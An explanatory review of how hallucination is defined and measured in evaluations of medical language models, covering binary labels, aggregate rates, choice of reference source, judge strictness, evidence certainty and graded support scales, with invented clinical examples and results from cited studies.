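# Binary hallucination labels and aggregate error rates in medical language model evaluation: what each hides

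## What a hallucination evaluation in medicine measures

A hallucination evaluation tests how often a language model produces unsupported statements. In medicine the result is usually a single percentage, the share of sentences, claims or answers that a checker marked as hallucinated. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because some tasks are harder than others and partly because researchers measure hallucination in different ways.

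The definition of hallucination that fits most of these studies is content in a model's output that the chosen source or reference does not support, but studies differ in what they include. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, covers only statements that contradict the patient's record. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as hallucinated even when its only fault is that it lacks essential details. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) also treats leaving out something important as a type of hallucination, whereas *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) counts omissions separately from additions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, lists differing definitions among its reasons for not pooling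 any results.

Two tasks recur in this literature. In medical question answering, a model answers a question, perhaps from an exam or a worried patient, either from memory or after a web search. In clinical summarisation, a model condenses a consultation transcript or the notes from a hospital stay into a short document for the record. Evaluators can check a summary against its source text, but for an answer to a general medical question they have to choose a reference, which may be an exam's answer key, a guideline, or the web pages the model cited.

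### From a model's output to a percentage

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of every step of the measurement. The output is a paragraph that a language model wrote about the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. The same model, under different instructions, then split the paragraph into 30 claims. A claim is a single checkable statement, and one sentence may contain several. The source, the text the claims have to agree with, was the rest of the man's hospital notes. The system retrieved the most relevant facts from these notes for each claim. The model also served as the judge, which is the person or model that decides whether the source supports a claim. It labeled 27 claims Supported (90%), 2 Not Supported (7%) and 1 Not Addressed (3%).

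Most evaluations use a binary label, a yes-or-no verdict on whether a claim is hallucinated. To get a single hallucination rate from this score sheet, an evaluator has to decide how to count the third category. It contains one claim, that the patient had arrived with vomiting, which the retrieved notes never mention. The rate is 10% if that claim counts as a hallucination and 7% if only the Not Supported claims do. The distinction between the categories is also not very clear. One of the two Not Supported claims gave the wrong reason for putting the man on a breathing tube. The other was that he had a history of heart muscle disease, and the judge marked it Not Supported because the retrieved notes did not mention it, which was also true of the vomiting.

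The same sequence works for question answering. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked five models 1,200 medical questions and requested supporting links with each answer. GPT-4 split the answers into statements. For example, a sentence that gave the share of men (28.4%) and women (1.2%) with a certain gene variant who develop disease from iron overload became two statements, one for each sex. GPT-4 then checked each statement against every page the answer cited, and a statement passed if at least one page supported it.

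What comes out at the end is an aggregate rate: the number of units marked as errors, divided by all the units judged. The unit of analysis is whatever the researchers chose to count. Wu and colleagues reported two versions, in terms of success rather than error:

- statement-level support = statements with at least one supporting source ÷ all statements
- response-level support = responses in which every statement has support ÷ all responses

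In the same set of answers from GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement. The choice of unit also affects what a judge can assess. Chung and colleagues split a set of hospital summaries into 4,182 sentences and into 9,108 claims. Of the sentences from summaries written by doctors, 19.8% were fragments, instructions or questions that could not be true or false.

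The degree of support is how far a source bears out a claim. It does not measure the strength of the evidence, which depends on the quality of the medical research behind the claim. For example, a web page may state outright that a remedy works when the only trial had a dozen patients. The page fully supports the claim that the remedy works, but the evidence is poor.

### Faithfulness and factual correctness

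Faithfulness is agreement with the source that the model was given, and the sentence about the breathing tube is an error of this kind. Doctors do intubate patients for worsening septic shock, so the sentence contains no medical mistake, but this man's notes show that doctors intubated him for procedures. Factual correctness is agreement with medical knowledge, whatever the source contains. *MedHal* (Mehenni and Zouaq, 2025), a dataset for training and testing hallucination detectors, includes the false statement that insulin is the most common first-line treatment for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The correct answer is metformin, and a reader can recognize the error without a patient's record.

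A claim can be true even if the source text doesn't support it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the article, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Some extrinsic hallucinations were true. For example, one model correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, but that figure comes from 2020 models summarising news and may not hold for newer models or for medicine.

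In medicine, tests of faithfulness to the source and of clinical correctness can give very different results. Dua and colleagues extracted 33,522 facts from doctor-written discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions and found support for only 18.8% of them in the earlier notes. A test of faithfulness to those notes would count the other four-fifths as hallucinations. Dua and colleagues are explicit, however, that missing support does not make a statement clinically wrong. Much of a discharge summary may come from decisions made that day, conversations with the patient, or the doctor's own synthesis.

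Both tests can end in the same yes-or-no label. In MedHal, a statement counts as factual if everything in it is verifiable from the context provided or from established medical knowledge, so one label covers both kinds of error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares a faithfulness rule with a factual rule, using general-knowledge questions rather than medical ones. An answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness rule if any claim in it lacks support in the reference answer. It is a hallucination under the factual rule only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a specific claim that is false. Both rules accept a correct answer with nothing added and reject a wrong one, but a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

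That disagreement can greatly change a result. The model GPT-5.4 judged the same 300 answers under two sets of instructions. With instructions in the style of the faithfulness rule, it marked 144 answers that a human annotator, following the factual rule, had accepted. With instructions that spelled out the factual rule, it marked 40 such answers, but now also missed 17 that the annotator had marked.

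### How the benchmarks developed

Early medical benchmarks scored whole answers as right or wrong, so they made little use of sources or individual claims. *Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) altered multiple-choice questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States to induce errors, for instance by replacing the correct option with "None of the above". It also asked models to recall the title or link of a research paper. It scored each response 1 or 0 and reported both accuracy and an exam-style mark that gave +1 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Later evaluations checked smaller units. Wu and colleagues (2024) checked statements, and Chung and colleagues (2025) checked claims. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors review 450 model-written clinical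 notes sentence by sentence. Whole-answer scoring is still used. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection in general, finds benchmarks that score responses, spans of text or claims, and some that combine several levels.

### Two summaries with the same score

An invented case shows what the final percentage leaves out. A 71-year-old woman tells her doctor, "I've been dizzy for about two weeks, mostly when I get up from a chair. On Tuesday I had to grab the table or I'd have gone over." She mentions that her daughter drove her in. The doctor measures her blood pressure, reads out 98 over 60, and tells her, "That's low. Stop the amlodipine today, and come back in a week so we can measure it again." Amlodipine is a drug that lowers blood pressure.

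Two models each write a four-sentence summary of the transcript. The judge uses a lenient threshold that accepts partial or indirect support, so it marks a sentence only if the transcript contradicts it or contains no support for it.

| Summary | Sentence | Support in the transcript | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | She has been dizzy for about two weeks, mainly on standing. | Full | Not hallucinated |
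| A | She has nearly fallen several times. | Partial: she described one near-fall | Not hallucinated |
| A | The doctor stopped her amlodipine because it had lowered her blood pressure too far. | Indirect: the doctor never named the cause | Not hallucinated |
| A | Her daughter is a nurse. | None | Hallucinated |
| B | She has been dizzy for about two weeks, mainly on standing. | Full | Not hallucinated |
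| B | Her blood pressure was 98 over 60. | Full | Not hallucinated |
| B | She should keep taking amlodipine. | Contradiction | Hallucinated |
| B | She is to return in a week for another blood pressure reading. | Full | Not hallucinated |

Each summary has one marked sentence out of four, so each has a hallucination rate of 25%. The invented fact in A is about the daughter's job and is probably harmless, but the error in B reverses the doctor's instruction. If nobody catches it, a woman already close to falling stays on a drug that lowers her blood pressure.

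Information is lost at two points here, the first being when the judge labels a sentence. "She has nearly fallen several times" exaggerates what the patient told her doctor, but it gets the same label as the accurate sentence about her two weeks of dizziness. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, has a middle grade, "partial", for claims that have a basis in the record but are meaningfully imprecise. With only two labels, a judge has to put such claims on one side or the other. A strict cut, which accepts only full support, would mark them, so A would have three marked sentences and a rate of 75%, while B would stay at 25%. An invention and a direct contradiction also share a label. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) raises a similar objection to FactCC, an automatic checker with two classes, whose verdicts offer no gradation between a mild paraphrase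 and a complete fabrication.

Adding up the labels causes the second loss. Before that, a reader can see from the table that the marked sentence in B concerns a drug. The resulting "25%" shows neither which claims failed nor their clinical consequence, meaning what an error could change in the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter gives the example of a consultation summary that wrongly reports vomiting. The error could lead to the wrong care if the summary says the patient vomited, but it probably changes nothing if the summary says the patient's wife did. Reiter concludes that a system with more hallucinations may be better if fewer of them do damage.

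An aggregate rate also hides how errors are distributed across documents. Together, the two summaries have two marked sentences in eight, again 25%. The rate would be the same if one summary had contained both errors and the other none, although a doctor could then have relied on the error-free one. The rate also doesn't show the number of errors, since 25% can mean two sentences in eight or two thousand in eight thousand. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read Indian prescriptions, gives both consequence and the number of events as reasons for reporting counts in three tiers of severity instead of one blended rate.

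Most aggregate rates are calculated by adding up binary labels, so the two are not competing methods. These rates leave out whatever the labels leave out, and the addition loses more information. For example, the labels in the table don't record that A exaggerated the near-falls, so no rate calculated from them can show it.

A rate can also be based on graded scores. In *AgenticSum* (2026), a language model rates each clinical summary from 1 to 5 for unsupported or fabricated content, and such scores can be averaged. Suppose the judge of the two summaries gives each sentence 1 point for full support, half a point for partial or indirect support, and 0 for no support or a contradiction. Summary A then averages 0.5 and summary B 0.75. The averages differ because B's other three sentences are more accurate than A's, a difference that is not visible in their identical 25% rates. But the grades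 measure support, not harm, so B scores higher even though it keeps the patient on amlodipine.

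## What a claim is checked against

A hallucination label describes how a claim relates to one chosen source, so even an evaluator who makes no mistakes can pass a claim against one source and fail it against another. In an invented case, a 66-year-old man whose father died of a heart attack visits his doctor. A language model writes the note and adds a link to a clinical trial. One claim in the note is that the man should start taking daily low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. An evaluator could check this claim against any of four texts.

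| Source | Relevant content | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the consultation | The doctor tells him, "Start a baby aspirin every day, so you don't have a heart attack like your dad." | Full |
| Full patient record | A hospital letter from two years ago, after a bleeding stomach ulcer, with an instruction to avoid aspirin | Contradiction |
| Cited paper | A trial in which aspirin reduced first heart attacks among men aged 45 to 59 | Partial: he is older than anyone in the trial |
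| Current guideline | A recommendation against starting aspirin for this purpose at 60 or older | Contradiction |

The claim passes when checked against the transcript, whether the cutoff is lenient or strict. It passes against the paper only under the lenient cutoff, and fails against the record and the guideline under both.

All of these labels are correct. If the note is meant to record the consultation, the transcript is the right source, and a note that left out the aspirin would be worse. But an evaluation that uses only the transcript cannot detect the doctor's mistake, and a man who has already had a bleeding ulcer goes home to take aspirin. Checking the claim against the patient's record would expose the problem. Checking it against the current guideline would too, because of his age, but an evaluator using an edition from before the recommendation changed might have passed the claim.

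A source can also be incomplete. Dua and colleagues found support in hospital notes for less than a fifth of what doctors wrote in discharge summaries. A source can also be wrong, as when it is a transcript made by an ambient scribe, a program that transcribes a consultation and turns the transcript into a clinical note. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) argue that a safe scribe has to cope with speech-recognition errors as well as stay faithful to the transcript. If the program transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", a note with the higher dose matches the transcript but not what was said in the consultation.

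In question answering, the reference can affect a model's score. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from several kinds of source. Accuracy was about 90% on structured guideline recommendations and lower on narrative guidelines and systematic reviews. Each kind of source had different questions, so some may have been harder. Even so, an overall accuracy figure would depend on how many questions came from each kind of source.

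### Literal checking and clinical inference

An evaluator who has chosen the transcript as the source must still decide how literally to read it. The problem is clear in SOAP notes, a standard format for recording a consultation. The letters stand for Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (what the doctor observes or measures), Assessment (the likely diagnosis) and Plan. Doctors routinely translate a patient's everyday words into medical terms, and they write down diagnoses they never spoke aloud. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that literal checking counts this ordinary clinical work as hallucination.

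One study took 100 anonymized transcripts from specialties including cardiology, dermatology and family medicine, and had a language model write a SOAP note for each. A model then judged the claims in each note in two ways. The literal judge was instructed to mark anything that nobody had directly stated in the conversation. The inference-aware judge was instructed to accept paraphrases, medical synonyms and any reasonable inference that a trained clinician would draw. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the literal judge and 9.1% with the inference-aware one. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

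The paper includes one full consultation, with a man who has had burning stomach pain for three weeks, and a list of verdicts on claims about him. Some of them are:

| Claim | Basis in the consultation | Literal judge | Inference-aware judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | He has nausea but no vomiting | Hallucinated | Supported |
| He takes lisinopril | He takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucinated | Supported |
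| Gastroesophageal reflux disease | Burning that rises into his chest and wakes him at night | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | None, but it is standard care | Hallucinated | Supported |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Allergy to sulfonamides | He named only penicillin when the doctor asked about allergies | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

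The four claims on which the judges disagree need different kinds of support. Emesis means vomiting and Zestril is lisinopril, so a judge could accept the claims about them without inferring anything about the patient. The reflux diagnosis requires an inference from his symptoms. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but the inference-aware judge accepted that claim because clinical guidelines recommend one, so it was relying on the guidelines instead of the transcript. A reader of the note, however, will assume that the referral was part of the doctor's plan.

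Vachhani and colleagues also gave the inference-aware judge relevant entries from databases of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names for each claim. That judge could look for support anywhere in the consultation, whereas the literal judge compared each claim only with facts from the same section of the note. The literal judge would therefore flag a treatment plan that took account of a penicillin allergy the patient had reported, because the allergy belonged under Subjective and the claim under Plan. This flaw in the literal judge has little to do with inference. The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% reflects all of these changes together, and the results don't show how much of it comes from accepting clinical inference.

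The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a match between averages. If the annotators mark ten of 100 claims and the judge marks nine, the judge may have marked nine of the same ten or nine entirely different claims. Vachhani and colleagues do not report how often the judge and annotators agreed on individual claims, how many annotators there were, what instructions the annotators had, or which model wrote the notes. The researchers work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so has a commercial interest in how evaluators score such notes.

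Still, the examples are convincing evidence against the strictest literal checking, because a 35% rate that includes the use of "emesis" for "vomiting" is a poor measure of fabrication.

### Whether invented diagnoses can pass

The opposite worry is that a judge who accepts inference will also accept diagnoses the model made up. The inference-aware instructions partly guard against this by requiring the judge to mark any specific drug, dose or duration that has no equivalent in the consultation, any test nobody mentioned, and any diagnosis the doctor neither stated nor could have inferred from the symptoms. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that accepting inference does not make the judge permissive toward real fabrications, since both judges rejected the claims about colorectal cancer and sulfonamides.

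Those two claims are easy cases. Nothing about a man's stomach pain could imply that his relatives had cancer, and the allergy conflicts with his own answer. Neither claim appears in the note the paper prints for this consultation. That note does contain two other details missing from the transcript, his age (54) and a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The man said he had smoked for about fifteen years but not how much, so the figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day. The age might have come from his chart. The pack-years look more like a guess presented as a medical calculation, and the published list of verdicts covers neither detail.

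A plausible diagnosis is harder to judge. The doctor in this consultation told the patient they would need to do some tests, ordered a breath test for a bacterium that can cause ulcers, and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach. The printed note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" under Assessment, without "suspected" or "probable". The inference-aware judge accepted the diagnosis because the patient took ibuprofen daily, had typical symptoms and a family history, and was due for the breath test. These are good reasons to suspect an ulcer, but nobody had confirmed one. A doctor who opens the file a year later may read the entry as an established diagnosis.

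*When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a benchmark for the same task by other researchers, applies a stricter rule. Under its prompt, models may use only what the dialogue explicitly states. They may not infer anything, add normal examination findings or invent diagnoses, and they must preserve any uncertainty in the dialogue. If the conversation contains nothing for a section, the model should write that there is no information. The reflux diagnosis would violate this rule. So would the phrase "alert, in no acute distress", which appears in the printed note about the man with stomach pain and which Vachhani and colleagues' judge accepted as a standard summary.

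A direct test would add wrong but plausible diagnoses to accurate notes and count how many the judge accepts. For example, gallstones can also cause pain after meals, so an evaluator could add them to this man's assessment. Vachhani and colleagues report no such test, so it is unclear how often their judge would accept an invented diagnosis. An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two conventions by labeling inferences separately, as CuraView does with its grade for indirect support.

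### Support from a source and strength of evidence

The ulcer diagnosis is a problem mainly because the note is too certain, and the same thing happens when models summarize research. A summary can report what a study found and still leave readers with far too much confidence in the finding. To see how, it helps to know how medical reviewers rate evidence. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty:

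- **High:** the true effect is very likely to be close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.
- **Very low:** the true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate.

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies usually starts with a low one. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have a high risk of bias, have conflicting results (inconsistency), tested different patients or treatments from the ones in question (indirectness), or had too few participants for a precise estimate (imprecision). They can also raise it, for instance when an effect is very large.

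A certainty rating applies to a particular finding and is separate from the size of the effect. A Cochrane systematic review of cholera vaccines found that two doses of one vaccine reduced cases by 37% at one year and by 64% at two years. The reviewers had high certainty in the 37% but only moderate certainty in the 64%. A summary that omitted these ratings would contain no false statement, but its readers wouldn't know that the larger reduction was less certain.

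The problem is worse when the study is weak. Suppose the paper on a small trial with no placebo group ends with the sentence "Treatment X reduces migraine attacks." A model can repeat that sentence faithfully, yet a GRADE reviewer might rate the certainty of the evidence very low and write that the effect of X is very uncertain. Checking the model's claim against the paper's conclusion can't reveal the overstatement, because it is already in the paper.

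If the paper concludes that X "may reduce" attacks and the model drops the "may", the summary departs from its source. A careful judge can catch the change, but a judge who checks only the drug, the condition and the direction of the effect will miss it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) uses the term "weak hallucination" for a statement that contains no false fact but misrepresents the strength of the evidence. The study compares how much certainty papers express in their abstracts, discussions and conclusions, to assess whether models that learn only from abstracts would pick up a misleading level of certainty. If these sections differ, naming "the cited paper" as the source is not precise enough, because a claim could match the abstract but be too strong for the discussion.

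Some evaluations check certainty separately from support. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) gives a judge model six questions about certainty, including whether a summary leaves out hedging words and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact. These questions compare the summary with its source, so they would catch the missing "may" but not the sentence copied from the weak migraine trial. *Gavel* (2026), which covers the evaluation of long-document summaries, includes a more demanding checklist that covers whether a summary states the level of certainty, the reasons for lowering it, the study design and the number of participants. A summary of the migraine trial that included these details would at least warn readers that the evidence is weak.

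### Summaries that are broader than the research

The most detailed measurements of this kind of overstatement come from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three changes between the original and the summary:

- a finding about a specific group becomes a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective"
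- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one
- a description of results becomes a recommendation

One of the originals reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. It omits the dose, the comparison with placebo, the length of the trial and the lack of effect on body mass index. A binary judge could easily pass this sentence because the trial found that the drug improved blood sugar control.

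Peters and Chin-Yee counted how often a summary drew one of these broader conclusions when the original had not. The results for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals include the effect of a prompt that told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request with a warning against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
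| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The warning made the problem worse in three of the four models that received it. These percentages also understate how often models broadened narrower conclusions, because 20 of the 100 abstracts already contained a broad one. The highest possible score was therefore 80%, and Llama's 73% means that it broadened the conclusions of 73 of the remaining 80 abstracts.

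Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries of the same articles that human experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles themselves in this respect.

These results measure how far summaries depart from their sources, but not whether the broader conclusions were wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original text without assessing the evidence behind it, and they accept that some generalizations are justified. They also used a yes-or-no label. One source said caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and the summary said it "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralization, just like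 the much more serious change to the dulaglutide result. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested how people and models interpret such sentences. It showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion came in a general form ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense form and a hedged form. Laypeople rated the general statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. These results raise a concern about using language models as judges, because a model that interprets "statins reduce the risk"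 more broadly than a scientist would may also judge differently whether a given trial supports it. The study does not replicate the 2025 one, since it doesn't measure how often models broaden a conclusion.

### How models handle weak evidence

A language model could warn readers about weak evidence by grading it. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models can grade evidence and whether they contain information about its strength that they fail to express. The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, and 20,611 of those claims had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. It tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

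A model's internal states are the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these states at the end of each claim and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the claim's grade from them. In a separate test, each model was asked to choose the grade itself from the four levels. The classifier was right for 47.1% of the claims in the median model. The models' own answers were right for 22.2%, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight graded examples. Random guessing would get 25%. The comparison excludes six of the 22 models because they gave no usable answers without examples.

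The gap is large, but 47.1% is slightly below the 48.5% that answering "low" every time would have scored, since 1,501 of the 3,093 graded claims in the test set were graded low. The AUROC is a better measure of how well a classifier separates the grades, with 50 as chance and 100 as perfect. The median here was 71.8, so the internal states carry some information about the grade. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim did better, at 78.9, and adding the internal states to it did not help. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the internal-state classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, the score fell to 52.0, about chance. The classifier had mostly learned which wording goes with which grade in this collection, and Tayebi Arasteh also describes the signal as largely lexical.

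The grades are another limitation. All but 741 of the graded claims come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database of randomized trials. Tayebi Arasteh graded these by sorting the trials' automatically generated risk-of-bias scores into three bands, so "low" usually means that a trial was in the middle band, not that a panel of experts had applied GRADE. The models also saw only the claim, without the trial behind it. A person who read only that a drug reduced pain at six weeks would have little idea how well the researchers had run the trial. The results are a good reason not to trust a grade that one of these models gives an isolated sentence, but they don't show how well the models would grade claims if they could read the research.

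Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, includes the abstracts or full texts of the studies that the reviewers used. Each question compares an outcome under two treatments, and a model can answer that it is higher, lower or the same under the first, or answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions.

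The models did worse as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence fell. They did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a definite answer. A prompt that told them to consider the study design and grade the evidence did not remove the pattern. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the individual studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. That comparison is partly circular because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies agreed.

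These results matter for hallucination checks because the source is often a single trial. A trial can fully support a claim that cites it, but a judge may still find the claim too strong when checking it against a Cochrane review that weighs that trial with others.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

Medical knowledge also changes over time. In *Beyond the Factual vs. Hallucinatory Dichotomy*, Afroogh, Poreesmaiel and Jiao (2025) argue that simply dividing responses into factual and hallucinated ignores this. They propose three categories for medical responses: currently verifiable, tentatively examinable and predictive. They call the scheme a "veridicality gradient", which suggests degrees of truth, and they also emphasize "temporal verifiability", or when someone can check a response.

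Judging by their names, the categories cover only whether a claim can be checked today. MedHal's false statement that insulin is the usual first treatment for type 2 diabetes belongs in the same category as the correct one about metformin, since a judge can check both now. Predictions also vary in how well evidence supports them. Nobody can verify today whether a patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years, but an estimate from a study of 100,000 similar patients deserves more confidence than a guess. The scheme would keep a judge from marking a reasonable prediction as a hallucination because its outcome is still unknown. The judge would still need a source, a degree of support and, ideally, a rating of the evidence.

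Whether a guideline supports a claim can depend on the edition. Tayebi Arasteh's collection includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomized trial overturned them. A guideline could have fully supported a claim in favor of one of these practices before the trial and contradicted it in the next edition. An evaluation that checks claims against guidelines therefore needs to record which edition the judge used. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell later whether a marked claim was invented or just out of date.

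## How degrees of support are reduced to yes or no

Support for a claim comes in degrees, so a judge who has to answer yes or no needs a rule for where to draw the line. A binary label is in effect a threshold on a graded judgment. Suppose a judge can give each claim one of four grades: 1 for a contradiction, 2 for no support, 3 for partial support and 4 for full support. The evaluator chooses a cutoff c, and every claim with a grade below c counts as hallucinated. Four grades allow three different cutoffs:

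| Grade | Strict cut (c = 4) | Lenient cut (c = 3) | Contradictions only (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Full support | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| 3: Partial support | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| 2: No support | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| 1: Contradiction | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

Readers can't recover the degree of support from a yes-or-no label. If only contradictions count as hallucinations, for example, an invented allergy gets the same label as a documented one, as long as the record doesn't contradict it.

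Some evaluators collect the grades and then apply the cutoff. Others write the cutoff into the judge's instructions, for example by telling the judge to accept partial support. This produces no grades, so anyone who wants to try a different cutoff has to judge all the claims again.

### Four grades for discharge summaries

*CuraView* collects both a grade and a yes-or-no verdict. For each sentence in a discharge summary, the system retrieves related facts from the patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and other records. A language model then grades the sentence, and the grading function works in this order:

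1. If the sentence conflicts with the evidence, the grade is E4 (contradiction).
2. If there is no conflict but the support score is below a set threshold, the grade is E3 (no support).
3. If the score reaches the threshold but the evidence is only indirect, the grade is E2 (weak support).
4. If the score reaches the threshold and a record states the fact explicitly, the grade is E1 (strong support).

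The example for E2 is the sentence "the patient has diabetes" about someone whose record shows long-term metformin treatment but no diabetes diagnosis. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes and polycystic ovary syndrome. Vachhani and colleagues' literal judge would probably have marked such a sentence, and their inference-aware judge would probably have accepted it.

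E1 and E2 differ in the kind of evidence, and the scale has no grade for partial support. If a sentence names the right drug but adds a reason that the record doesn't mention, its support score has to fall on one side of the threshold in step 2, so the four grades already include a yes-or-no decision about support.

*CuraView* counts E3 and E4 as hallucinations and E1 and E2 as acceptable. Counting E3 goes beyond the paper's formal definition of hallucination, which covers only contradictions. The paper reports results at both cutoffs and treats contradictions as the more urgent safety problem. Its software reruns the detection if the verdict and the grade disagree.

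To create errors for the test, the researchers took the narrative section of real discharge summaries for 50 patients and had a language model rewrite some sentences to be wrong but plausible. "Aspirin 81 mg" might become "aspirin 325 mg", or "no history of diabetes" might become "history of diabetes". Six of the seven error types contradict the record, so the researchers graded them E4. The seventh is an invented event, such as an appendectomy the patient never had, and they graded it E3. The test set contained 1,103 sentences, and the researchers used the log of the model's changes as the answer key. When they reviewed a sample by hand, they agreed with about 97% of the labels.

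They compared Qwen3-Plus, a large commercial model from Alibaba, with three versions of the smaller open model Qwen3-14B. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of planted errors the detector found) with precision (the share of its flags that were right). A perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | Only E4 counts | E3 and E4 count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained on filtered examples | 0.831 | 0.823 |
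| Qwen3-14B, trained on unfiltered examples | 0.803 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 0.791 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 0.554 | 0.777 |

Qwen3-Plus is far ahead of the untrained Qwen3-14B when the cutoff counts only contradictions as errors, but clearly behind it when the cutoff also includes unsupported sentences. The untrained model's recall was 43% at the narrower cutoff and 75% at the broader one. About 95% of the errors in the training data were contradictions, and if the test set was similar, the model must have graded many contradictions as "no support". That mistake doesn't show at the broader cutoff, because both grades produce the same label.

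Qwen3-Plus had the opposite problem. Its precision fell from 84% to 54% when E3 counted, so nearly half of the sentences it flagged were ones nobody had altered. Some of those flags may have been correct, because the answer key treats every unaltered sentence as accurate, and Dua and colleagues found that doctors' own summaries contain much that the notes don't support. In one published false alarm, the detector gave an E3 to a sentence about intravenous fluids for dehydration because the procedure records didn't mention them. The patient had received the fluids, but only the discharge instructions implied it. An answer key made by altering sentences is therefore a good test of whether a detector finds contradictions, but a much weaker test of whether it can tell E2 from E3.

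The cutoff also affects the comparison with other methods. The paper compares its best score for contradictions, 0.831, with the 0.639 scored by a simpler checker, which used Qwen3-Plus and an ordinary text search to decide whether each sentence was consistent with the record. Qwen3-Plus inside *CuraView* is a closer match to that checker, and it scored 0.658 when E3 and E4 both counted. This reduces the advantage from 0.192 to 0.019, so most of the reported gain seems to come from the extra training and the narrower cutoff.

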